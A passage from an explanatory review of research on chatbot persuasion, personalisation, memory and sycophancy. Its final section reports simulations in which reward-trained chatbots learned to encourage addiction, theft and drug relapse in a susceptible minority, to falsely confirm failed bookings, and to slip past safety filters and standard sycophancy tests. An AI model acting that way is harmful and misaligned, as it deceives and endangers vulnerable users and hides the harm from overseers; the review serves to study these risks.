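The most persuasive models and prompts tended to make more checkable claims per conversation. Across prompts, each additional claim was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion. By that measure, using personal data added as much persuasion as between one and two extra claims. More claims often meant lower accuracy. When the March version of GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Its persuasiveness does not seem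 to have come from the falsehoods themselves, because telling another model to make things up did not significantly increase persuasion.

This supports the sceptics' argument that a message that persuades one person tends to persuade others. Persuasive chatbots could still do harm, however. The researchers estimated that the most effective combinations of model, prompt and training shifted people's views by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points among those who initially disagreed. An organisation with a persuasive model could therefore influence many people without knowing anything about them.

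### Adapting to heart rate and pupil size

All the experiments so far used information that people had provided about themselves. *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026) used involuntary reactions, which are closer to the signals a short-video feed collects. Twenty-four participants wore a virtual-reality headset that recorded their heart rate and pupil size. Each held four conversations with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against an opinion they had chosen from a list. In two of these, the model received measurements from each turn. The participants did not know this until halfway through the session.

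During the first half, the chatbot's average persuasiveness rating was 3.75 with the measurements and 2.33 without them, on a 7-point scale. Over the whole session, opinions moved 0.57 points further towards the chatbot's position when it had the measurements (95% interval 0.06 to 1.07). Participants moved towards the chatbot in 25 of 47 conversations with measurements and in 12 of 46 without.

A 7-point scale spans six points, so a shift of 0.57 corresponds to 9.5 points out of 100. That is more than twenty times the gain that Hackenburg and colleagues found from personal data. Bodily signals might be that much more useful, because they change during the conversation and may reveal a reaction the person would not put into words. But the interval runs from 1 to 18 points out of 100, so the study gives only a rough estimate of the effect.

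The experiment also cannot show that the measurements themselves made the difference, because the model received them together with instructions to infer the participant's state, choose a suitable tone and adapt its argument. In the other conversations, it had neither. In a preliminary test, judges saw signs of adaptation to emotion in 251 of 252 judgements when the model had both the measurements and the instructions, but in only 38 when it had the instructions alone and 7 when it had the measurements alone. This shows that the combination changed the replies, but not that the model read anyone's emotions correctly.

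The chatbot also asked questions less often when it had measurements and instructions, with 68% of its replies containing a question mark, compared with 92% without them. A more assertive chatbot might be more persuasive even if its guesses about the user are wrong. The study had no control group whose chatbot received the same instructions with another person's heart rate, which would have helped to separate these explanations.

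After Wei and colleagues told participants about the sensors, the gap in ratings shrank from 1.42 points to 0.33. The effect on opinions showed no clear sign of shrinking too, but the study was too small to detect anything less than a large change. The disclosure always came halfway through, so tiredness or familiarity may also have affected the ratings.

### Why the results differ

People's ratings of a message are a poor guide to its effects. A participant in the headset study told the researchers that the chatbot's points were "quite valid" but had not changed their mind, and Hölbling and colleagues warn that such ratings may overstate persuasion. Ratings can also miss an effect. In Caffier and colleagues' second experiment, tailored posts raised more money than generic ones, even though people rated GPT-4.5's tailored and generic posts as equally persuasive. Personality studies that rely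 on ratings may therefore have measured how much people like messages in their own style, which would still matter to a company that wants people's approval.

Sample size matters at least as much. Hackenburg and colleagues needed tens of thousands of conversations to estimate the gain to within about 0.2 points. Judging by their margin of error, a similar experiment would need roughly 40,000 conversations to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 0.43 points. Hackenburg and Margetts had 8,587 participants, and Salvi and colleagues had 900. If the true gain is that small, a study of a few hundred people will find a significant effect only when chance greatly exaggerates it. This could explain some of the apparent conflict between large and small studies, particularly if researchers are more likely to publish positive results.

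The measured benefit of tailoring also depends on how good the generic message is. A well-informed argument from GPT-4 leaves less room for improvement than a weak slogan. In a conversation, even the generic version is partly personal, because a model with no profile of a participant can still respond when they say, for example, that a carbon tax would hurt rural drivers. Experiments on conversations therefore measure the value of data beyond what people reveal as they talk. However, other changes raised the persuasion effect well above 8.5 points, so Hackenburg and colleagues' small result for tailoring does not mean that their models had reached the limit of how far people can be persuaded.

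Researchers also mean different things by tailoring. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) describes three approaches: signalling to people that a message is meant for them, giving them information about themselves, and matching the content to whatever drives the behaviour in question. Knowing a person's age and gender may help a writer choose an example but reveals little about why that person opposes a policy. The written explanations in Hackenburg and colleagues' first study should have been much more useful, but the conversations that used them produced estimates of +0.06, −0.06 and +0.62 points. Richer data in the later studies did not clearly help either. On this evidence, collecting more facts about someone does not make a chatbot much better at changing their political opinions.

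The topic may explain some of the remaining variation in results. Most of the experiments with weak results concerned public policy, where a relevant fact can move all kinds of people in the same direction. People may buy the same phone for different reasons, so matching an advert to the buyer's motives might help more. The positive results from Matz and colleagues include some for consumer products, and the donation study found a gain in one of its two experiments. However, these studies also differ from the policy experiments in their measures, data and sample sizes. A fair test would use the same method and a large sample for both kinds of topic.

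### Learning from one person's responses

These experiments largely tested models that had a description of the participant but no earlier conversations with them. Participants had agreed to take part and were paid, whereas ordinary users can close a political argument as soon as it bores them. The models are also dated. Salvi and colleagues used GPT-4, and Hackenburg and colleagues finished collecting data in May 2025. Newer models may make better use of personal data, or their generic arguments may have improved just as much. Some trials follow people over several days, but they address other questions, such as whether users come to rely on a personalised chatbot.

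No experiment tested a chatbot that learns which approach works on a person from that person's repeated responses, as a short-video feed does when it revises its estimate after every clip. Wei and colleagues' chatbot received new measurements at each turn but had no procedure for checking whether its last change of tone had worked. Hackenburg and colleagues' reward model learned from earlier participants, and its parameters stayed fixed during conversations with new ones.

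A supplement maker's chatbot could, in principle, learn which approach works best on Ruth, the night-shift nurse. It might try frightening her about her sleep on some days and offering her a discount on others, record whether she buys magnesium, and use the more successful approach more often. But it would learn slowly because purchases are rare. If fear led to a sale 8% of the time and the discount 5% of the time, the company would need to try each approach about 1,050 times to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standards. At one attempt a day, this would take almost six years.

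The feed's task is much easier. In the earlier example, Ruth had a 55% chance of finishing a clip about sleep and a 38% chance of finishing one about recipes. By the same standards, distinguishing these two rates would take about 130 clips of each kind, which she could watch in a few evenings.

The chatbot's disadvantage is somewhat smaller than these figures imply. A company can favour an approach that seems to work without being statistically certain of it. It can also count smaller signs of success that occur more often than sales, such as a click on a product page or a question about the price. It can start from the responses of similar customers, as a feed does with a new viewer, but this works only if similar people respond alike to the same pitch and differently from other people.

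## How people respond to personalised chatbots over days and weeks

Short-video feeds affect people through repeated use, but most experiments on persuasive chatbots last a few minutes. A few longer trials have followed people who talked to a chatbot every day. Their feelings about the chatbot changed by about the same amount whether or not it had information about them. The personalised chatbots in these trials received notes on their users but were not trained to keep them coming back.

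### Five days of relationship advice

Google DeepMind's trial most directly separates the effects of repetition from those of personalisation. Akbulut and colleagues randomly assigned 992 participants to a chatbot that had no personal information, one that remembered earlier sessions, or one that had a profile from an intake survey. The survey covered personality, values, politics, health and recent life events, and typically took 26 minutes. Participants had five daily conversations about relationships, each lasting 15 to 20 minutes. On a 7-point scale, they rated the chatbot with memory 0.80 points more personalised than the one with no personal information, and the chatbot with a profile 0.94 points more.

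After each session, participants chose one of seven pictures of overlapping circles, scored from 1 to 7, to show how close they felt to the chatbot. Closeness in the control group rose by 0.15 points per session, or 0.6 points from the first session to the last, and it rose at a similar rate in the other groups. Averaged over the five days, closeness was 4.16 in the control group, 4.18 with memory and 4.22 with a profile. Perceived competence and usefulness also rose in every group, and participants described their conversations as increasingly deep, again with no significant difference between groups.

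On the last day, the researchers tested whether participants relied on AI too readily by asking them for up to 20 uses for a paperclip and offering money for each valid one. An "AI assistant" window showed ten plausible suggestions, such as resetting a router, and ten supposedly impossible ones, such as slicing bread. The personalised groups did not accept significantly more of the impossible suggestions. But everyone saw the same prewritten list, so the task tested whether people's trust carried over to a different kind of advice, not whether they would accept bad advice tailored to them.

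### Where the personalised groups differed

The trial did find some differences, but most come from exploratory analyses that the researchers did not register beforehand or correct for the number of tests.

| Group | Difference from the control group | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | Number of personal disclosures grew faster, by 0.096 per session (d = 0.08) | Exploratory |
| Memory | Accepted 0.48 more of the ten plausible suggestions (d = 0.17) | Exploratory |
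| Memory and profile | Less willing to act on the chatbot's advice after session one, by 0.34 and 0.39 points on a 7-point scale | Exploratory |
| Memory and profile | Agreed less that it is acceptable to seek advice from chatbots, by 0.22 and 0.15 points | Exploratory |
| Profile | More comfortable asking an expert for advice, by 0.30 points on a 7-point scale | Registered outcome, but the researchers changed the planned analysis |

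Here d is the size of an effect in standard deviations. For outcomes measured daily, the researchers calculated the standard deviation using only the variation left after allowing for each person's usual level. This makes d larger than if they had used the full variation between people.

Even if personalisation had no effect, comparing two groups with the control group on 16 outcomes would on average produce one or two significant differences by chance. The results for disclosures (p = 0.011) and plausible suggestions (p = 0.027) could easily be among them. Accepting a plausible suggestion was also a sensible way to earn ten cents.

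The disclosure result deserves a follow-up because it is based on what people wrote rather than on self-reports. A language model counted the feelings, opinions, experiences and facts about themselves that participants shared. By the fifth session, the faster growth amounts to about 0.4 extra disclosures, mostly opinions and experiences. If the effect is real, memory could slowly reinforce itself, because people would share more with a chatbot that remembers more, and it could then store more.

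The result for advice is statistically stronger, but it probably has little to do with memory. In session one, the memory group's chatbot had no earlier conversations to draw on and differed from the control version only in its system prompt. That prompt described it as a personalised assistant and included instructions to keep generic replies to a minimum and to match the user's tone, the last of which is missing from the published control prompt. These instructions alone apparently lowered willingness to act on the advice by 0.34 points, while similar instructions with a full profile lowered it by 0.39.

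Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people may resist advice from a model that seems to know them before they have built any rapport with it. This could explain the profile group's reaction, but it fits the memory group less well because their chatbot knew nothing about them yet. The instruction to personalise may have made that chatbot's replies worse or presumptuous. Jain and colleagues likewise suspected that such an instruction, more than the information in a profile, made chatbots agree with their users.

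Willingness to act on advice rose in all groups over the week, and fastest in the profile group. On the published estimates, that group's gap shrank from 0.39 to about 0.19 points by the last session, and the memory group's from 0.34 to about 0.26. These are stated intentions, which may not match what people do. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a separate trial in which 75% of people who had discussed a personal matter with GPT-4o for 20 minutes later said they had followed its advice.

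### A month with and without memory

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) describes a longer trial with 2,028 British adults. Participants talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, about either their emotional lives or government policy. For half of the participants, the chatbot was given summaries of their previous conversations and told to use them.

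Memory had no significant effect on how likeable, engaging or helpful people found the chatbot, or on their emotional and social health, even though participants noticed it. When asked whether the chatbot seemed to remember earlier conversations, they gave an average rating of 83.6 out of 100 with memory and 33.0 without. *MEM-STRESS* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a stress-management chatbot that remembered data from a wearable device. Users found it more personal but did not rate its recommendations as better.

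Memory shifted people's ratings of the chatbot 2.98 points towards "friend" on a 100-point scale from "more like a tool" to "more like a friend" (95% interval 0.47 to 5.50). It also raised their rating of how conscious AI assistants seem by 4.53 points. Both effects are small, but they suggest that people can come to see a chatbot as more of a companion without enjoying it more.

The chatbot's manner had larger effects. Kirk and colleagues made some versions of the model cold and formal and others "relationship-seeking", meaning that they expressed emotion, claimed to have had experiences and showed a personal interest in the user. Compared with the cold versions, the relationship-seeking ones moved people 14.48 points towards "friend" and raised apparent consciousness by 11.01 points. They also increased sadness at the end of the week's conversations by 6.04 points and interest in future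 AI companionship by 5.83.

These figures overstate the importance of manner relative to memory, because the researchers compared chatbots made warmer with chatbots made colder, but compared having memory only with not having it. Still, among people whose chatbot had no memory, the warm versions seemed 13.2 points more personalised than the cold ones. A friendly manner can make people feel known by a system that has no information about them. This supports the view that a single model can influence a wide range of people without learning how they differ.

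### Whether repeated use causes the change

Akbulut and colleagues assigned people to groups at random, so their trial is good evidence that personalisation did not cause most of the rise in closeness, but weaker evidence that repetition caused it.

The topics changed daily and became more personal. Participants began by describing an ideal relationship. On the third day they discussed someone who drained their energy, on the fourth a time when someone had hurt them, and on the fifth a difficult conversation they needed to have. The paper does not report varying the order, so the later topics may account for some of the added intimacy. About 10% of those who finished the first session did not finish the fifth, and the analysis leaves them out. If people who disliked the chatbot were more likely to quit, the results would be too favourable.

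The trial also had no group that went five days without talking to the chatbot, so it cannot show that the conversations caused one of its more worrying results. People in the control and memory groups became less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice, while the profile group stayed about as comfortable asking friends and experts as before. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot drawing on a large stock of survey data feels more like a machine and is therefore a less natural substitute for people. The trial also cannot show that comfort with AI advice rose, because the question changed from one about chatbots such as ChatGPT or Gemini to one about the chatbot participants had just spent a week using.

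Other studies show that people can grow either more or less fond of a chatbot as they keep using it. In the month-long trial, people's feelings of being understood by the chatbot and connected to it fell by 1.70 points a week. People first rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, but the gap shrank to 4 points by the end because they tired of the warm versions and grew to like the cold ones more. Helpfulness ratings did not differ significantly between the two.

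At the same time, sadness at the end of the week's conversations rose by 1.92 points a week. Most of the rise came in the last week, when participants were about to lose access. Kirk and colleagues interpret this as "wanting" separating from "liking", a pattern known from research on addiction. They found this pattern in 23% of participants, whose sadness rose while their enjoyment fell. But they counted even tiny changes, so the 23% doesn't estimate how many people became dependent.

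At the end of the study, participants could spend a few unpaid minutes saying goodbye to the chatbot, and 44% did. Their odds of doing so were twice those of people in a separate study who had talked to it only once. This is one of the few behavioural measures, but the researchers did not randomly assign people to the two studies.

Smaller or less controlled studies give similarly mixed results. In *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026), average helpfulness ratings for a companion chatbot rose from 4.94 in the first week to 5.14 in the second, but users wrote shorter messages. In *MemUse* (2026), a four-month study, participants' sessions fell from 13.4 to 10.3 a month, while the words they wrote per session rose from 152 to 245. *MemUse* interprets this as a sign of deepening engagement. However, participants had a target of about 2,000 words a month, which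 they could conveniently reach by writing more in fewer sessions.

Growing familiarity with a chatbot might also make people easier to influence, but one study found no clear sign of this. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), 3,160 people received a chatbot to use for everyday tasks. Average trust in it rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a 5-point scale over the first four weeks. For the next eight weeks, some people's chatbots quietly argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted the conversation. Their opinions moved by only 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 after a single openly persuasive conversation, and the effect did not clearly grow across weekly surveys. One reason the effect was small is that the subject never came up for 40% of them.

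### Ratings from two years earlier

In these trials, personal information reached the chatbot through its prompt. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, compared this method with training on users' own ratings. They invited back 530 people from 52 countries who had rated chatbot replies in 2023. In 2025, each participant talked to four versions of a Llama model without being told which was which:

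- the ordinary model
- a model whose prompt contained personal information
- a model further trained on the pooled ratings from the 2023 study
- a model trained on the same ratings that also learned a short numerical code for each person, which it received along with that person's messages

On a scale from 0 to 100, people rated the model trained on pooled ratings 4.33 points above the ordinary model, and the model with individual codes 5.78 points above it. Pooled training therefore achieved about three quarters of the benefit. The 1.46-point difference between the two trained models was statistically significant, so ratings from two years earlier still contained some useful information about the individual. But when participants ranked the four models after talking to them, the rankings of the two trained models did not differ significantly.

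The model with personal information in its prompt scored 3.61 points below the ordinary one on average, but the gap depended on the kind of prompt. Prompts listing demographic facts led to an average rating of 52, while prompts summarising the person's stated preferences and past conversations led to 59, about the same as the ordinary model. The prompted models also gave shorter first replies, averaging 262 characters compared with 306 for the ordinary model and 355 for the trained ones. People tended to prefer longer replies, and after the researchers allowed for length, the prompted models were no longer significantly less likely to be people's first choice. The result is weak evidence that people dislike chatbots with memory.

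Training on ratings also changed the chatbot's manner. On scales from 1 to 10, another language model rated the trained versions 0.50 points more sycophantic and 0.63 points more relationship-seeking. Participants rated replies with these traits higher, although they valued specific answers more. The month-long trial suggests a problem with training on such ratings, because a relationship-seeking manner lost much of its extra appeal within twenty sessions. If a company relies on first impressions, its regular users could like the chatbot less than expected but be sadder to lose it.

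### How much the null results rule out

The trials count against the idea that memory alone makes people attached to a chatbot or willing to accept anything it suggests, but they don't rule out smaller effects. Akbulut and colleagues designed their trial to detect differences of at least 0.30 standard deviations, and had about 330 people per group instead of the planned 380. For an outcome measured once, a trial of that size has only about a one-in-four chance of detecting a true difference of 0.10 standard deviations, even before correction for multiple tests. The published figures for closeness are compatible with anything from a 0.23-point decrease due to memory to a 0.28-point increase, which would be almost half the rise seen over the five days.

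The memory group's chatbot also had little to remember in the five-day trial. It could draw on an average of two earlier sessions, or 30 to 40 minutes of conversation, while a regular ChatGPT user may have months of stored chats. The month-long trial partly addresses this limitation, since about twenty sessions of memory still did not make the chatbot more appealing.

A larger gap is that nobody had trained these chatbots to maximise return visits. DeepMind's personalised prompt told the model to use only relevant details, let the user guide the conversation and avoid escalating its emotional tone. The trials therefore tested the effect of giving a fairly restrained chatbot personal information. They did not test a chatbot that a company had optimised for each user's engagement.

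Paying participants makes engagement even harder to study. DeepMind paid participants $20 an hour, plus a $4 bonus for finishing all five sessions. The three groups dropped out at similar rates, but this is weak evidence of whether unpaid users would return more often to a chatbot with memory.

People may also fail to notice or report an influence that shows in their behaviour. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026), 240 participants ranked three shares, discussed them with a chatbot that recommended a ranking, and then ranked them again. When the chatbot related the same evidence to a participant's circumstances and values, 59.2% changed their ranking, compared with 35.0% when it did not. Participants said they felt more influenced, but they did not rate the chatbot as significantly more trustworthy, likeable or correct. This was a single session about a financial choice,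 and a sample of 240 could miss modest differences in ratings. Even so, similar ratings do not show that two chatbots affect behaviour similarly. Neither of the longer trials reports whether memory made the chatbot more agreeable, as memory profiles did with several models that Jain and colleagues tested.

An average can hide serious effects on a few people. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined some very heavy users, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with chatbots within months. After either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation lasted more than twice as long on average. The chatbot's replies may have kept these people talking, or people who were already attached may have both talked longer and brought up romance. Such users are probably too rare in a general sample to affect its averages, and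 nobody can use a chatbot that much in a paid trial with sessions of five to twenty minutes.

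## Whether training on user ratings teaches models to target susceptible users

If some users rate flattery or false reassurance highly, training on ratings could teach a chatbot to recognise those users and flatter or falsely reassure them. Williams and colleagues showed this kind of targeting in simulations, where a chatbot learned to encourage harmful habits in a small minority of users while giving everyone else sensible advice. Nobody appears to have shown the same thing with real users' ratings. Studies of real people suggest that many, not just a susceptible few, reward a chatbot for agreeing with them.

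### How one model can treat users differently

A model shared by all users can still treat them differently, because its replies depend on their messages and the notes stored about them. Suppose flattery earns good ratings from people whose notes describe them as reliant on advice, and bad ratings from people whose notes describe them as independent. Training will then tend to produce a model that flatters the first group and is frank with the second, even if nobody writes a rule telling it to.

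Some invented ratings show when this pays. Suppose an honest reply scores 0.6 with everyone, while flattery scores 0.9 with gameable users, who reward such tactics, and 0.3 with all others. If a share p of users is gameable, flattering everyone scores an average of

0.9p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.3 + 0.6p

and flattering only the gameable users scores

0.9p + 0.6(1 − p) = 0.6 + 0.3p.

| Share of users who are gameable | Honest with everyone | Flatters everyone | Flatters only gameable users |
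|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.600 | 0.312 | 0.606 |
| 20% | 0.600 | 0.420 | 0.660 |
| 50% | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.750 |
| 60% | 0.600 | 0.660 | 0.780 |

A model that recognises gameable users perfectly gains from flattering them however few there are, whereas a model that cannot tell users apart gains from flattery only if more than half of them are gameable.

Real cues identify gameable users imperfectly, which matters a lot when such users are rare. In this example, flattery gains 0.3 with a gameable user and loses 0.3 with anyone else, so it raises the average rating only if more than half of the users who show a cue are gameable. If 2% of users are gameable, the others outnumber them 49 to 1, so the cue has to be more than 49 times as common among gameable users. Suppose 80% of gameable users and 5% of the others have a certain kind of note. Among 1,000 users, that is 16 gameable users and 49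 others, so flattering them all would lower the average rating. If only 1% of the others had such a note, or about 10 people, flattery would raise it.

If flattery raises ratings by G among gameable users and lowers them by L among others, it raises the average rating in any group where the gameable share is above L / (G + L). When other users mind flattery only a little, the model can misjudge who is gameable more often and still come out ahead. With a gain of 0.30 and a loss of 0.10, the threshold is a quarter, compared with a half when the gain and loss are equal.

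The influence of gameable users on training also depends on their share of ratings, not their share of users. If 2% of users are gameable but rate replies five times as often as everyone else, they supply about 9% of the ratings.

### Four simulated settings

Williams and colleagues tested what a chatbot learns when a developer repeatedly trains it on thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels. They used another language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to write roughly 128,000 conversation openings in four settings.

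| Setting | Situation | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | The user describes an urge, such as drinking, gambling or stealing | Encourage the urge |
| Booking assistance | The chatbot tries to book a flight, hotel, restaurant or event, but gets an error message that the user cannot see | Claim success, carry on as if nothing had happened, or talk the user out of booking |
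| Action advice | The user is unsure whether to do something harmful, such as start smoking or neglect their medication | Leave out the drawbacks, which made users more likely to do it |
| Political questions | The user asks a question that reveals their politics | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already had safety training. Another copy of Llama rated each reply from the user's point of view, from 1 to 10, in three settings, and GPT-4o mini did the rating in the action-advice setting. The researchers treated the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up examples and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down examples. They then trained the model on these with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which learns from separate good and bad examples instead of pairs of answers to the same question. The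 updated model held new conversations, and the cycle continued until the ratings stopped rising.

At first, all the simulated users were gameable. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and then became more extreme. In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist addicted to scratch cards asked for reassurance about taking medication from work and selling it to pay for gambling. The trained chatbot called this a "temporary loan" and advised her to keep an eye on the inventory so nobody would notice.

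Some of the settings are more plausible than others. A false booking confirmation could fool even a careful user. In the action-advice setting, the researchers made harmful choices turn out well for the user in the short term, which they acknowledge is unrealistic. The therapy setting is unrealistic if every user is gameable, because many people who ask for help with an addiction would object to a chatbot that encouraged it.

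### A gameable minority of 2%

The researchers therefore repeated the therapy experiment with a mixture of gameable users and others. For each user, the chatbot received a memory section covering their job, history, patterns of thought and character traits. The gameable users' traits implied that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot, while the other users' traits implied that they were independent and could make their own decisions. The simulated ratings from the two groups differed accordingly.

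Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while advising the rest appropriately. Williams and colleagues saw little sign that the effect would disappear if that share were smaller.

The worked example suggests why so few users were enough. The researchers wrote the traits specifically to distinguish the two groups, so the model had an almost perfect cue. How they chose training examples may also have helped. If they selected the top sixteenth of all conversations pooled together, as their pseudocode indicates, a 2% minority that gave the highest ratings could have supplied nearly a third of the thumbs-up examples.

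In a version of the experiment where 10% of users were gameable, the researchers had the trained model write out its reasoning before each reply. They gave it two descriptions of the same restaurant owner, who had stopped taking methamphetamine three days earlier and feared that exhaustion would cost him his job. When the memory section described him as overly dependent on the chatbot's guidance, the model told him to take a small dose. When it described him as open to other ways of managing stress, the model's written plan was to remind him of the consequences of relapsing.

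In its reasoning about the dependent version, the model said it aimed to validate his beliefs "to keep him coming back to therapy". More often, it justified harmful advice as good for the user. These passages show that the description changed the model's stated reasons as well as its advice, but they are weak evidence of a deliberate strategy. The researchers used an extreme prompt that repeatedly asked the model for its deeper motives, and a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it arrives at a reply.

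### Safety data, filters and standard tests

Developers would normally add safeguards to this kind of training. Williams and colleagues first mixed in standard safety data (examples of better and worse replies to difficult requests). This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in therapy conversations, even when safety data made up 75% of the training data.

They then used GPT-4o mini to remove harmful conversations before training. They tried a general instruction to look for harm, a longer list of principles, a five-point harm scale, and a version that used the rejected conversations as bad examples. Filtering often helped, but no version was clearly the best. In the booking setting, a filter stopped the chatbot from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but the chatbot learned to steer users away from booking instead. This happened even though the researchers had told the filter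 that users could not see the error messages and that hiding an error was deceptive.

In therapy talk, the filter removed most of the blatantly harmful conversations, but the model still learned to be consistently harmful from the borderline ones that remained.

Meta had a milder version of this problem when it trained a chatbot on real users' heart reactions. Han and colleagues found that their model for predicting hearts sometimes gave justified refusals low scores, because users rarely reward a chatbot for refusing. Filtering unsafe examples from the data helped only slightly, so they relied on a separate safety reward to counteract the bias.

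The standard tests did no better at revealing the harm in the simulations. One sycophancy test checks whether a model changes its answer to a quiz question when the user suggests an answer. Another checks whether it gives kinder feedback on a poem, argument or maths solution if the user claims to have written it or to like it. Williams and colleagues also ran a test for toxic language. Training often made no difference to the scores, even when all the users were gameable. When only 2% were gameable, the trained model's scores were indistinguishable from the original model's.

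These tests probably miss the harmful behaviour because they include no users who resemble the gameable ones. Adding safety data improved the test scores but did not remove the behaviour from therapy conversations, so a developer could mistake a better score for a safer model. Checking the model's replies to the kinds of users who appeared in training works better. Language models used to review such conversations detected blatant encouragement of harm but often missed subtle steering.

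Harmful behaviour also increased when the researchers trained three sizes of Google's Gemma-2 model, the largest with 27 billion parameters, so the problem is not limited to Llama or to very small models. The 2% result, however, comes from Llama-3-8B, and nobody appears to have published a direct replication on a newer model. Better safety training might make newer models harder to corrupt, but they may also be better at recognising gameable users.

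### Whether natural cues would be enough

A description of someone as gullible comes close to telling the model that the person is gameable. Williams and colleagues checked whether the result depended on this by changing the cue in four ways:

- **Clear messages.** They removed the memory section, but the user's message still made it fairly clear whether the person was gameable. The model learned the harmful behaviour faster than before.
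- **Ambiguous messages.** They removed the memory section and made the two kinds of user hard to distinguish. The model struggled to tell them apart from a single message but had no trouble in conversations with two turns.
- **Identical openings.** Only the rest of the conversation could reveal the user's type. The model behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with other users.
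- **Favourite colour.** The memory section implied that gameable users liked red and the others liked blue. The model again learned faster than it had from descriptions of gullibility.

The researchers suggest that the word "gullible" may have made the safety-trained model more cautious and slowed its learning. The checks show that a model can learn to target people based on a subtle or even meaningless cue. But half of the users in these checks were gameable, which makes targeting much easier than when 2% are.

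The results for identical openings show how much easier. If half of all users are gameable and the model singles out 75% of them along with 20% of the others, then 79% of the people it singles out are gameable. If 2% of users are gameable, the same rates give

(0.02 × 0.75) / (0.02 × 0.75 + 0.98 × 0.20) = 0.07

so only 7% of those people would be gameable. With the ratings in the worked example, flattering them would be a losing strategy. The model could adjust by flattering people only when the evidence was much stronger, and the researchers themselves expect its error rates to change with the share of gameable users. But they did not test natural cues and a 2% minority together.

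Real memory notes probably fall between these extremes. The studies of donated ChatGPT data found notes about loneliness and fear of failure, but far more about ordinary facts and preferences. A note that Ruth, the night-shift nurse, worries about her sleep is weak evidence that she would reward false reassurance, since many worried people want a straight answer. A long conversation in which she repeatedly rejected bad news would be stronger evidence.

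Williams and colleagues also trained models on conversations of up to ten turns, because theories of manipulative recommenders predict more influence when a system plans further ahead. They found no significantly greater harmful behaviour than with conversations of one or two turns. They attribute this to unstable training and expect better methods to make such influence more effective. For now, their experiments support concerns about quick flattery and deception more than concerns about slow changes to what people want.

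### Why it matters who gives the rating

Developers also train models on ratings from paid workers. A worker who compares two answers to someone else's question usually gives the model no information about themselves. The model can learn what impresses these workers on average, including confident mistakes they fail to notice, but it cannot adapt to an individual's weak points. Workers who hold the conversations themselves are an exception, because they reveal something about what they like.

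User ratings come with much more context. Han and colleagues trained a model to predict heart reactions from the rated reply and up to ten earlier turns of conversation. The model could therefore have learned that certain kinds of people, or people in certain moods, respond especially well to certain kinds of reply.

In Meta's live test, hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. Users in those conversations may simply have responded more strongly to a general increase in warmth, and the study did not test whether the chatbot had started treating susceptible people differently. The helpfulness score fell by about 4% when hearts were given the lower weight and by 16% when they were given the higher weight, so the increase in approval came with some loss of quality.

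Some developers replace human raters with an AI judge, but the judge may still reward agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a language model write scoring rules for 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The rule for social harmony rewarded replies that avoided contentious corrections, even when the user had the facts wrong. The researchers then trained a small Llama model with a judge that applied these rules, and compared the results with those from training on rules that favoured the opposite values.

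After 1,000 training steps, models trained to express values that the researchers had chosen as likely to encourage sycophancy agreed inappropriately with 39.9% of test messages, compared with 36.9% for models trained on the opposite rules. With 20 randomly chosen values, the differences went in both directions. A developer can therefore make a model more sycophantic without user ratings, but the effect was modest and depended on what the rules rewarded.

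### How much people reward agreement

The worked example assumed that most users dislike flattery. This is plausible when a chatbot encourages theft, but less so when it takes the user's side in a quarrel.

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) analysed people's choices between pairs of replies, which the AI company Anthropic had collected to train helpful chatbots. The paper scored the pairs on 23 features and found that whether a reply matched the user's beliefs and preferences was among the best predictors of which one people chose. People also tended to choose truthful replies.

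In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested the appeal and effects of sycophancy in three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the most realistic one, 800 participants discussed a conflict from their own lives over eight turns with a chatbot randomly assigned to endorse their behaviour or disapprove of it.

| Outcome of the live conversation | Difference with the sycophantic chatbot (7-point scales) |
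|---|---|
| Quality of the replies | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of using the chatbot again for similar questions | +0.61 |
| Belief that they had been in the right | +1.03 |
| Willingness to apologise, make amends or change | −0.49 |

In the other two experiments, participants imagined being the person in a dispute whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. They read a single reply and then wrote a message to the other person. About 75% of those who had read a critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a sycophantic one. Participants trusted the reply less when they were told an AI had written it than when they thought a person had, but this did not significantly weaken its effect on their judgement.

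These are substantial effects for such short exchanges, but the comparison exaggerates how much people prefer flattery to ordinary honesty. In the live experiment, described in a 2025 preprint by Cheng and colleagues, one chatbot was instructed to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Neither was told to weigh both sides. A chatbot that tactfully pointed out a user's mistake might have earned better ratings than one told to condemn the user's actions.

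Cheng and colleagues also found no personal trait, such as age, personality or attitude to AI, that significantly changed how much better people liked the sycophantic replies. Studies of this size can easily miss such differences. Still, if nearly everyone rewards mild flattery to a similar degree, identifying susceptible users would do little to raise a model's ratings.

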